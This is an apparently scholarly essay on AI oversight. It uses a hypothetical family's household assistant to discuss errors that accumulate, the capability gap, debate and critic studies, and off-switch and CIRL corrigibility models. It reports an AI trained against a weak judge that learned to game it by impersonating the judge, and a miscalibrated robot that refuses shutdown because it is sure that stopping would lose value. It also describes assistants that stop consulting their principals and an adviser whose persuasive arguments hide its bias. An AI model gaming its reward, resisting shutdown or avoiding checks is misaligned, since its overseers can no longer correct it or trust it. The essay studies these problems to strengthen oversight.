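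The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sets out an extreme version that the philosopher Warren Quinn described in 1993. A man known as the self-torturer wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. Each move brings money and no noticeable increase in pain, so he always prefers to make it. After 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain. His preferences run in a circle, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but would rather be at 0 than at 1,000.

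Once a week, before he decides, the self-torturer can try every setting and feel exactly where he is heading, so his difficulty isn't a lack of information. The Brandts would have the same difficulty even if the assistant showed Ruth an honest picture of life after 52 handovers. She might dislike the picture and still see no reason to refuse this week's job, which makes almost no difference to how the year turns out.

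The philosophers Tenenbaum and Raffman base their solution on what they call vague projects, which people complete at no definite moment. Running one's own household seems to be such a project. Ruth can hand over the school forms and still be running hers, but not if she hands over everything. She could therefore reasonably stop after the thirtieth job for the sake of the project, even though handing over the thirty-first would do no noticeable harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions Chrisoula Andreou's proposal that people whose preferences form a circle can still judge some of the outcomes acceptable and others not. On Sundays, Ruth could then ask whether the family's present way of living is acceptable, not just whether the latest change improved it.

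The problem can also arise without circular preferences. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman called Kay can't say whether a six-day beach holiday with her children is better or worse than a two-month painting course, and adding a seventh day to the holiday doesn't settle it. An assistant might exchange her seven-day holiday for the course, and later exchange the course for a six-day holiday. Kay would have no strong reason to object to either exchange, but she would have lost a day at the beach and gained nothing.

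A reader made a similar objection in the comments on Christiano's *Corrigibility*, which defends AI systems that act on people's short-term preferences. The reader argued that to show such a system is safe, one would have to prove that no sequence of actions leads from the present to a terrible outcome with every step preferable to the one before, and doubted that this was true. This test is too strict, because nobody could prove it about a human adviser either, and a harmful path may exist without the assistant ever taking it. But the objection does show that a principal's approval of each step does not guarantee a good result, even when the assistant has judged each short-term preference correctly.

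### Correcting drift when the principal drifts too

Christiano's *Corrigibility* offers a partial answer. He considered how an AI's values might drift as people combine copies of it into more capable systems, and argued that the system will keep trying to correct this drift unless the drift is large enough to destroy the system's corrigibility.

Simple arithmetic supports him, provided the principal's own judgement stays fixed. Suppose the assistant's estimate of what the Brandts want drifts 1 point a month towards thrift, and Ruth's feedback each month removes a quarter of the gap between that estimate and her own judgement. The gap levels off at 1/0.25, or 4 points.

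Now suppose Ruth also gets used to how things are, so that her judgement moves 5% of the way towards the assistant's picture each month. The gap settles at 1/(0.25 + 0.05), or about 3.3 points, so she and the assistant seem to agree better than before. But her judgement now moves by about 0.17 points a month indefinitely. After ten years it is 19 points from where it began, and the assistant's picture is 23 points away. (If the slips were equally likely to go in either direction, her judgement would typically end up only about 2 points from where it began.) The assistant still accepts every correction and stays close to Ruth's judgement, but this no longer keeps either of them near what the family originally wanted.

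Ruth might welcome some of this movement, as with the family's growing taste for saving. Another comment on *Corrigibility* suggests that an AI should aim for what people would have wanted if it had not intentionally altered them. But the commenter acknowledges that an AI's "mere existence may alter them somewhat". The Brandts' assistant never set out to make Ruth thriftier, so a rule against intentional influence would not protect her.

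A fixed reference point, such as a note from the assistant's first week, would help more. Suppose rereading it moves Ruth's judgement back each month by 5% of the distance it has drifted from the start. Her judgement then settles 4 points from the start, and the assistant's picture settles 8 points from the start. But the note would have to cover the right subjects.

### Checking totals instead of single decisions

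Ruth has no time to review 1,000 small decisions, but she could review a few totals. Random errors tend to cancel in a total, while one-sided errors accumulate, so a total can reveal a bias that no single decision would. She needs a common unit for adding up the decisions and something to compare the total with.

| Total | Unit | Possible comparison | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | Pounds a year | Last year, allowing for price rises | Comfort given up to save money |
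| Risks accepted | Chance of a serious loss each year | The most the family would accept | Risks that the assistant didn't list |
| Karl's visitors | Visits a month | The months before the assistant arrived | Whether he enjoyed the visits |
| Choices of the cheaper option | Share of all such choices | The share Ruth would expect | How much each choice mattered |
| Control over the family's own affairs | None | None that is obvious | |

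Risk is perhaps the best candidate. Suppose the assistant accepts 50 separate risks for Ruth, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious loss in any year. She would sensibly ignore any one of them. Together they carry about a 1% chance of a serious loss each year, which she might well refuse. As with the old cable, she would probably learn nothing by waiting, but the assistant can add up the risks for her in seconds.

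Money is easier to count but can mislead. In the thin-shirt example, the family spends £2,000 less but is £1,000 worse off once the lost comfort is counted, so the error looks like a success on their bank statement. The assistant could include the lost comfort in its accounts, but it would use its own belief about what that comfort is worth. If it valued the comfort at £1 a time instead of £3, it would honestly report a gain of £1,000.

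Counting how often the assistant chose each kind of option avoids this problem, because nobody has to put a price on comfort. The assistant might report that it chose the cheaper option in 96 of its last 100 small purchases and ask whether that seems right. The figure doesn't prove an error, since some families would want that. But it lets Ruth check the assistant's belief about what her family wants, and correct it without any expertise, when reviewing the 100 purchases one by one wouldn't have been worth her time.

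Other totals have no natural unit. Ruth can count the hours she has gained and the calls her sister no longer makes, but she may be no more able to weigh them against each other than Kay is to weigh her holiday against her painting course. The number of household jobs the family could still do without help would be a rough measure of control. A better test might be to switch the assistant off for one week a year. The family would find out what they had forgotten how to do and who they no longer knew, without having to decide in advance what to count.

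### Totals that no single person can correct

Some of the cumulative effects that matter to the Brandts depend on what millions of other people delegate. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that humanity could lose its influence over economies, cultures and governments bit by bit, without any AI system trying to seize power. These institutions serve people partly because they need them, as companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Each time AI replaces people in one of these roles, the institution has a little less reason to respond to human wishes. Competition rewards the replacement, and the people who choose it may be right that it benefits them. Losing influence in one area could then make it harder to defend influence in another, for instance if wealth that no longer depends on workers is used to shape the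 law.

This argument about incentives is theoretical, and it doesn't depend on value-inference errors. Societies have sometimes dealt with harms that no individual could correct, such as air pollution, by making rules that bind everyone. Still, the argument implies a limit to what individual principals can achieve through correction. Ruth can take back Jonas's school forms whenever she likes, but if most other parents use assistants and the school has closed its office, she will have nobody to ring about them.

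## How detection changes as the capability gap widens

In the third year, the company behind the Brandts' assistant replaces it with a much more capable model. Ruth and Tomas know no more about insurance or wiring than before, so the *capability gap*, meaning how far an AI exceeds its principal in knowledge, speed and reasoning on a given task, has grown. Saying that the couple will now miss more of the assistant's mistakes could mean that they will catch a smaller share, that they will miss a larger number, or that the mistakes they miss will do more harm in total. People often confuse these claims, although each can be true without the others.

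### Share, number and harm

Suppose the old assistant got one decision in ten wrong and Ruth caught nine in ten of its errors. The new one gets one decision in a hundred wrong, but she catches only one error in five.

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that contain an error | 10% | 1% |
| Share of errors that Ruth detects | 90% | 20% |
| Decisions with an undetected error | 1% | 0.8% |
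| Average cost of an undetected error | £100 | £1,000 |
| Undetected loss per 1,000 decisions | £1,000 | £8,000 |

Ruth now detects a much smaller share of the errors, but slightly fewer get past her because there are fewer errors overall. The family still loses eight times as much as before, because each decision matters ten times as much.

The loss would grow even with a much smaller rise in the stakes. Undetected errors have fallen by only a fifth, so the family is worse off once the average missed error costs more than 1.25 times what it used to. If the cost per error stayed at £100, the family would also lose more once the new assistant made over 1,250 decisions for every 1,000 the old one made. Both changes are likely, since people give more work, and more important work, to an assistant that rarely fails. For example, when their fixed-rate mortgage ends, the Brandts would be more willing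 to let the new assistant choose the next mortgage than to let the old one do it. To hold the loss at £1,000 with the higher stakes, Ruth would have to go on catching 90% of errors, or the assistant would have to get only one decision in 800 wrong.

Ruth's detection rate can fall even if her judgment hasn't worsened. Suppose the old assistant made 90 obvious errors, such as paying a bill twice, and ten subtle ones in every 1,000 decisions. Ruth caught all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The new assistant makes two obvious errors and eight subtle ones in the same number of decisions. Her detection rate drops from 90% to 20%, although she is as good at catching each kind as before. We should expect some decline of this sort, because users report obvious errors and developers can test for them. But her checking also achieves much less, because it now catches two errors in every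 1,000 decisions instead of 90.

### Why errors may become harder to catch

Subtle errors may also make up more of the total because more capable systems make more plausible mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 AI models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge one another's solutions. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The weak models' solutions often contained contradictions, while a stronger model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looked sound. A wrong belief about what a family wants could easily have the same effect, since every later decision would be consistent with it.

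Weak checkers also tend to approve whatever they see. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that leading models had written to recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematical experts marked all 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. GPT-5's accuracy, averaged across its rates on correct and incorrect steps, was 86.5%. GPT-4.1's was 56.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The weaker checkers scored badly because they marked nearly every step as correct, so their approval looks much like that of a satisfied principal.

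In a household, the number of decisions also makes errors harder to detect. If the new assistant makes 4,000 decisions a week instead of 40, Ruth's ten minutes on Sunday allow 0.15 seconds for each. She could instead look closely at ten random decisions each week. Over a year, that would give her a fair idea of how often the assistant makes errors she can recognise, however many decisions it makes. But she would see only one decision in 400, so nearly all the individual errors would go uncorrected.

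The new assistant also finds options that nobody has offered the family. Instead of renewing the house insurance, it saves the Brandts £300 a year by entering them in a pool of 3,000 households that cover one another's losses under 90 pages of rules agreed by their assistants. One rule lets the pool delay payments for up to six months after a bad winter, and the assistant wrongly believes that the family wouldn't mind waiting. Ruth has no similar policy from last year to compare with the pool, and none of her friends has ever belonged to one.

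*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) modelled weaker AI overseeing stronger AI and found that oversight is less likely to succeed as the capability gap grows, though the size of the drop depends on the task.

### Which tasks are easy to check

Checking is often easier than producing, which is the main reason for optimism. Fitting five people's appointments into one week takes an assistant some skill, but Ruth can quickly see whether two of them clash. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, AI models solved 60% to 74% of a set of programming and logic problems, while the same models correctly judged whether a proposed answer was right 76% to 91% of the time. This comparison makes checking look easier than it is, since random guessing would judge half the answers correctly but solve almost none of the problems.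 Still, a principal who couldn't have done the work can sometimes tell whether it was done properly.

How much easier it is to catch a mistake than to avoid it depends on the kind of mistake. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that some false claims are easy to catch because they conflict with arithmetic, a cited source, a formal specification or a well-indexed fact, while others take essentially the same expertise to catch as to avoid. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, checkers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one given. When they wrongly rejected correct answers to hard problems, they had made a mistake in their own solution 39% of the time. On problems like these, checking an answer amounted to solving the problem again, and a checker's greater general ability improved its judgements only a little.

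Some value questions are easier to check than others. Ruth has an advantage over any AI because she doesn't have to infer what she wants from old messages and receipts. If someone tells her that the pool might keep the family waiting six months for a payment, she will think of Tomas's winters and know in a moment that £300 isn't worth it. The assistant got this wrong after reading three years of the family's messages. Checking the answer here is far easier than inferring it, and a more capable assistant doesn't make the checking harder.

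But someone first has to find the one rule in 90 pages that Ruth would object to. That requires knowing what she cares about, so the assistant that misjudged her is poorly suited to do it. She could read all the rules herself, but that would take an evening and some knowledge of insurance.

Ruth may also have no ready answer. Suppose the assistant proposes spending most of the education fund on a course for Lena, which would leave little for Jonas, who is still at school. Ruth can understand the proposal, but to judge whether it is right, she has to think through what she owes each child, which is the same work the assistant had to do to make the proposal.

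### Humans who work for ants

If the capability gap is wide enough, a principal might not understand the options at all. Examples are hard to give, because nobody can describe an option that people are unable to imagine. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy instead. He supposes that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and describes seven ways they might have done it through seven short memoirs by the ants' humans. He assumes that each method works as designed and asks whether the result would be a success by the ants' own standards.

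| Memoir | What the humans do for the ants | What happens | What the design loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | Disease kills whole colonies, and the humans have never studied disease | Whatever science could have done for the ants |
| 2 | Anything that brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies | The ants' safety, since they would be better off without humans |
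| 3 | Familiar tasks, with free time to study | They identify a deadly fungus but take no action against it | The use of what the humans have learned |
| 4 | Only pass on information | They can point out food and predators but can't explain infection | Any help that depends on ideas ants can't grasp |
| 5 | Act on their own theories, but only in ways ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, may not use an antifungal, and colonies collapse | The most effective remedies |
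| 6 | Anything that leaves sacred things, such as the ant hill, unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who stay on Earth and know nothing of it | Changes the ants might have liked, such as settling other planets in altered hills |
| 7 | Whatever ants would want if they understood all that humans do | A divided council decides that some ants should travel at nearly the speed of light | Guidance from wishes the ants actually have |

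If the humans do only work that ants can follow, the ants miss most of the help that humans could give, but if the humans are free to go further, the ants have no real say in what happens. The Brandts face a mild version of this choice. They could forbid the assistant to sign anything Ruth can't read in ten minutes. That rule would have kept them out of the pool, but also out of any other unfamiliar arrangement that would have suited them.

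Conitzer also distinguishes results that nobody understood in advance from results that nobody can explain to the principal even afterwards. In the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, people can see in hindsight that they should have expected it. The ants could not have foreseen the anteater farms, and no human could explain the farms to them later. Conitzer suggests that people might be in the same position with a superintelligent AI, harmed by something they can never identify.

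Ruth could not have foreseen the insurance pool, but she can understand it in two minutes once somebody explains the right rule, so she can still correct the error by leaving it. If nobody could explain a result to her, more time and fuller reports would not help her recognise what was wrong with it.

The principal might still notice that something was wrong. The ants don't understand farming, but anteaters are eating them. A colony could protect itself without knowing what a farm was if it could count its dead, compare the total with the years before the humans came, and send the humans away. Counting wouldn't help the ants in the sixth memoir, who are safe and comfortable and have no sign that they might have had anything better.

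The seventh memoir raises a difficulty for the idea of a value-inference error itself. The council is trying to find the ants' reflective preferences, but Conitzer doubts that there is a meaningful answer to find, because a creature that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. If he is right, then across a gap that large there may be no fact about the principal's wishes for an AI to get wrong. The council would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

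### Whether the gap could become that wide

The strongest reply is that the gap between AI and people may never be as wide as the gap between people and ants. Conitzer considers a version of this reply himself. Perhaps an AI will understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, or as well as a few generations of people could by working together. We would then be clearly less intelligent than the AI, but with enough effort and help we could still follow what it was doing and contribute usefully to decisions.

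The first reason he discusses for believing this is that human intelligence might already be close to the limit for minds of roughly our kind, which he finds implausible given how recently humans appeared. The second is that language and culture, with help from AI, might let people keep extending what they can understand. He finds this more plausible but sees no grounds for confidence in it. He cites quantum physics as evidence against it, since a century of work has brought little intuitive understanding.

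The physics example seems to be weak evidence about correction. People who have no intuitive picture of quantum physics still test its predictions and build machines with it, and a patient can decide whether to have a scan without knowing how the scanner works. Ruth likewise needs to know what a decision will mean for her family, not everything the assistant knows. People can also ask questions, which ants can't, and many consequences may still be explainable in ordinary words even when the gap in understanding is large. The ant analogy illustrates a possibility but gives no evidence about how likely it is.

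But the reply is less reassuring for the Brandts than for humanity as a whole. People collectively can still learn a subject that takes a lifetime, but Ruth has only ten minutes a week. She can't learn even a subject that takes a month, so she depends on someone to explain it through consequences she can judge. Her detection rate could therefore fall a long way even if the AI is not superintelligent.

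Conitzer also imagines an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual respect but has no access to what it is like to be human. He acknowledges that the ant analogy fits this case poorly. The principal would still have some information that the AI could not work out alone, so even a vastly superior assistant would have reason to keep asking Ruth how things seemed to her.

### Methods for helping a weaker judge

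*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger AI, usually with help from other AI. The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The method depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. In early experiments, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the advantage was smaller or absent when the judge could see everything.

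Two recent studies tested debate on people who began with strong or mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The participants judged fact-checked claims in 448 sessions with two debaters and 448 with a single adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology with 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. In both studies, the researchers made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time.

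| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

When judges in the COVID-19 study began with the right answer and a single adviser then argued for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. Debate protected judges from this, especially those who accepted the consensus. For the sceptics, debate's advantage over a single adviser was small enough to be due to chance.

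Debate produced modest gains. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the 57.6% accuracy is not far above a coin toss, and the debate group started ten points below the single-adviser group, which left it more room to improve. Judgements that people rated at 85 or more out of 100 for confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time, but these were little more than a quarter of the total. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Taking a vote on their separate verdicts produced the largest gains, so Ruth and Tomas might benefit from each writing down what they think before talking.

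Weaker AI judges benefited less reliably than people did. With no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a decline that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

### Advisers who are usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a case in which people knew that the AI was usually but not always right. This is more realistic than testing an adviser that is wrong half the time, which would be easy to outperform and which nobody would keep using.

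In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question an AI that, when asked directly, had answered three of the four correctly. Participants answered 71% of the questions correctly, slightly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the AI's original answers. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but those participants were more accurate when the AI was wrong.

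The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 such questions, reading GPT-4's answer and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help, and the two groups scored 73% and 74%. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They seem to have found support for some part of the answer and taken it as support for the whole. This kind of confirmation bias could easily affect Ruth, who would probably search for "household insurance pools" and find that they do save money.

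Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group was tiny and not randomly assigned, but the result suggests that seeing the AI's answer first may make a good checker less accurate.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a hopeful 2022 result from Samuel Bowman and colleagues, who found that people working with an AI did better than either the AI or people alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the AI for more than one exchange had done worse. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's word on the rest. This strategy works as long as people know things the AI doesn't, so it helps less as the AI learns more.

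Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. A judge who accepts everything an AI adviser says will score 75% if the adviser is right 75% of the time and 99% if it is right 99% of the time, but will detect no errors in either case. To learn whether oversight is keeping up with the capability gap, researchers have to report judges' accuracy separately for cases where the AI is wrong.

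### Criticism from another AI

A single critic is a simpler aid than a full debate. Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, had another copy of it agree or disagree, and had a weaker model judge the solution. In three of the five model pairs they tried, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with when the judge heard only the proposer's defence. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than later rounds of argument.

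In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges also summarised its critiques instead of checking them. In a review of transcripts, one of these judges checked the solution for itself in at least 67% of cases without a critic but in at most 31% with one, so an aid can evidently lead a judge to check less. The explanation is still a hypothesis, since there were only five pairs.

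Critics can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition mathematics, with rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval in ways other than answering correctly. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

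When the researchers also trained the model to act as a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when they rewarded correct answers directly. They had to limit critics to 150 words because in early trials critics won nearly every time by writing at length.

In a separate test, the critic was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to persuade the weaker judge. An honest and able critic may therefore detect a mistake by Ruth's assistant and still fail to convince her of it.

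### Judging without an answer key

These experiments all used questions with known answers so that researchers could count the judges' mistakes. Many value questions have no answer to check against. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective standard of truth, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied AI-judged debates on subjective questions and found that the judge's prior beliefs significantly influenced its decisions.

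Debate or criticism might still help by breaking a vague judgement into smaller claims, as Elasky and colleagues hope but have not tested. A critic could tell Ruth that the pool may delay payments after a bad winter and that Tomas earns little in winter. She can check the first claim against the rules and already knows the second, so she can easily decide about an unfamiliar arrangement. But the critic has to think of Tomas's winters, and one that shares the assistant's mistaken belief will not object, so the lack of an objection would prove little. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that when one AI checks another's work in economic theory, failing to refute a claim does not certify it.

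Success is harder to judge in the case of the education fund. When a debate moves someone from a false belief about COVID-19 to a true one, researchers can count it as a success. But suppose two AI systems debate whether to spend most of the fund on Lena's course, and Ruth, who had wanted equal shares for the children, changes her mind. She may have discovered what she would want on reflection, or she may have been swayed by the more skilled debater, and her change of mind would look the same either way.

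## Whether honesty about uncertainty makes the errors visible

So far Ruth has had to find the assistant's mistakes herself. An honest assistant could save her much of that work by saying where it is unsure what the family wants. Before accepting the higher insurance excess, for example, it could ask whether she would risk a £2,500 bill to save £180 a year. She could answer in seconds, and nobody would have to find the mistake later.

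Disclosure prevents an error only if the assistant is unsure in the right place and says so, and Ruth understands the question and knows the answer. Suppose the chances of these four conditions are 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, each assuming the ones before it hold. Disclosure then prevents 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 25%, of the assistant's value-inference errors. Perfect honesty would replace the 0.9 with 1 and raise the total only to 28%. An assistant that was unsure in all the right places would raise it to about 50%.

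### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models why an assistant might want to consult its principal. A robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering one action, worth U to the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

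Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts immediately | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Defers to a perfect judge | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |
| Defers to someone who stops a bad action with probability q and never blocks a good one | 7 − 6 × (1 − q) = 1 + 6q |

Asking is worth an extra 6q, where q is the fraction of bad actions the person stops. The gain is 6 if they stop every bad action, 1.8 if they stop 30%, and zero if they never recognise one. A good question can raise q by drawing attention to the right point, but the person still has to recognise the problem.

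Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational person who knows U is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain over the next best choice is the smaller of

E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0),

which in the example are 7 and 6. If the person lets the action go ahead, it must be good, and if she stops it, it must be bad, so the robot loses nothing by waiting.

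People also block good actions. If the judge does this with probability f, deferring is worth 1 + 6q − 7f. If the judge decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 0.5, which is less than acting without asking. For the same reason, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

The paper uses a rather favourable model of human error. The person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. Mistakes are therefore most likely when little is at stake. With β = 10, she allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and deferring is worth 4.4. Ruth's mistakes don't follow this pattern. The old cable in Karl's room matters a great deal, and she let it pass because she didn't understand the risk.

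Asking also takes time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that minor changes to the game can remove the robot's reason to defer, such as repeating the game, making the person less than fully rational, or attaching a penalty to feedback. In the example, if each question carries a penalty of 2, asking is worthwhile only when q is above one third. An honest assistant that expected Ruth to catch 30% of bad proposals would therefore calculate that it should stop asking her.

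### Errors the assistant is confident about

The calculation uses the assistant's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that the action is good, when the evidence supports only 70%. It expects 9.97 from acting and 9.99 from deferring to a perfect judge, so asking doesn't seem worth the 0.5 it subtracts for Ruth's time. At 70%, asking would have added 5.5 to the expected value, even after that subtraction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when people reason imperfectly, a robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want.

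An assistant may also have no belief about the thing that matters. When it replaced Hale with a cheaper roofer, it assumed that his coffee with Karl was irrelevant to whom to hire. If its model of the choice includes only price and workmanship, it can report every doubt it has about both without mentioning Karl.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that infer a person's preferences from the person's orders. Each robot assumes that an action's value is a weighted sum of a list of features, and tries to learn the weights. If the list is right and the person sometimes gives poor orders, a robot that acts on the best estimate of the weights does at least as well as one that always obeys. In simulations, robots whose lists were missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose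 lists had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the right list, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

A robot of this kind never follows an order if no set of weights could make it the best choice. Suppose Ruth tells the assistant to use Hale, which charges more than the other firm and is no better at roofing. If the model contains only price and workmanship, no weighting of the two could justify her order, so the assistant treats it as a mistake. An assistant that allowed for some further reason, even a vague one, could make sense of the order and might ask her about it.

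Milli and colleagues turned this into a test for missing features. They used a robot that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, picking the weights that make the person's orders most probable. Such a robot should agree with nearly any first order, because a single order is easy to explain. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often its estimate from one order alone would have led it to the same action. If it often would not have, the robot's list of features is probably incomplete, and the robot keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, the test improved the performance of robots with missing features and did not worsen that of robots with a complete list.

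Such a test would help the Brandts less, because they hired an assistant so they could stop giving orders. They had also never had to order anyone to choose Hale, because he was the roofer they called.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where the test fails even though the person gives plenty of orders. The person repeatedly picks the better of two actions, but the robot's model does not distinguish them. During the trial the robot sees her choose "that action" every time and concludes that it predicts her perfectly. Afterwards it repeatedly performs the worse of the two. The Brandts' assistant could make this mistake by filing both Hale and the cheaper firm under "roofer". Twenty years of invoices would then confirm that the family hires a roofer when the slates slip, but would give the assistant no reason to ask which one.

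### When confidence overrides correction

Carey also examined how a confident error affects a robot's willingness to be switched off. In the example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the person wants, and a safe action is worth 1. The robot has a 90% chance of having the right reward function. Otherwise, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 54 when it is worth −50.

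In 5% of cases (0.1 × 0.5), the robot therefore takes the action worth −50, whatever the person says. This contributes −2.5 to the average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, however wisely the person gives orders. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty robot is sure that shutting down would forfeit a large gain.

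If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This yields 1 if the robot is sound and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average, but it works only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the switch operates. Carey's examples support making the assistant obey corrections whether or not it has doubts. The Brandts' assistant already does this, since it restores Hale as soon as anyone tells it to, but it still won't raise the matter itself.

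### When each side knows something the other doesn't

An assistant with an accurate model may also have good reason not to ask. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of someone who wants to delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

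| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by allowing the code only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks. They again refuse on the old system, and the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

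Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make every decision without loss. If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always defer. Between these extremes, better information can lead to fewer questions. In a variant with three system versions, if the person can read only the first digit of the version number, the assistant asks every time, and the average value is 1. If the person can read the whole number, the assistant asks about only one of the two types of code, and the average rises to 4/3. In another example, letting the assistant send one more message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

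These results assume a perfectly rational person, free feedback and a single decision, and Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in practice. But the Brandts can't reach full communication on one page a week. If the assistant asks nothing about the roof, Ruth can't tell whether it had no doubts or sensibly decided that its doubts weren't worth her time.

One response is to make the assistant ask regardless. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness and avoiding irreversible effects above the task itself. An assistant built this way always waits for approval in the single-decision game, whatever each side knows. But Nayebi also proved that an assistant can be corrigible and still do harm on average. The person is guaranteed to benefit, or at least not lose, only if a vigilant overseer stops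 every action whose expected value is negative given what she has seen and been told. To do that, Ruth would have to work out correctly what a line about a fuse box implies for Karl. Truthfulness in this design also requires only that every statement the assistant makes is true, so an assistant that never mentions a doubt satisfies it.

### The adviser who answers every question truthfully

In the 2018 discussion of *The limits of corrigibility*, Wei Dai describes an honest assistant with a biased grasp of moral philosophy. This case is harder to deal with because the assistant does raise the issue. It tells its user that, on its best understanding of moral philosophy, the user should probably value something they currently don't, and it offers to set out the main arguments for and against. But it gives too much weight to some kinds of argument and too little to others, and its effort to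 present them clearly also makes them very convincing. Its honest answers to the user's questions don't expose the mistake.

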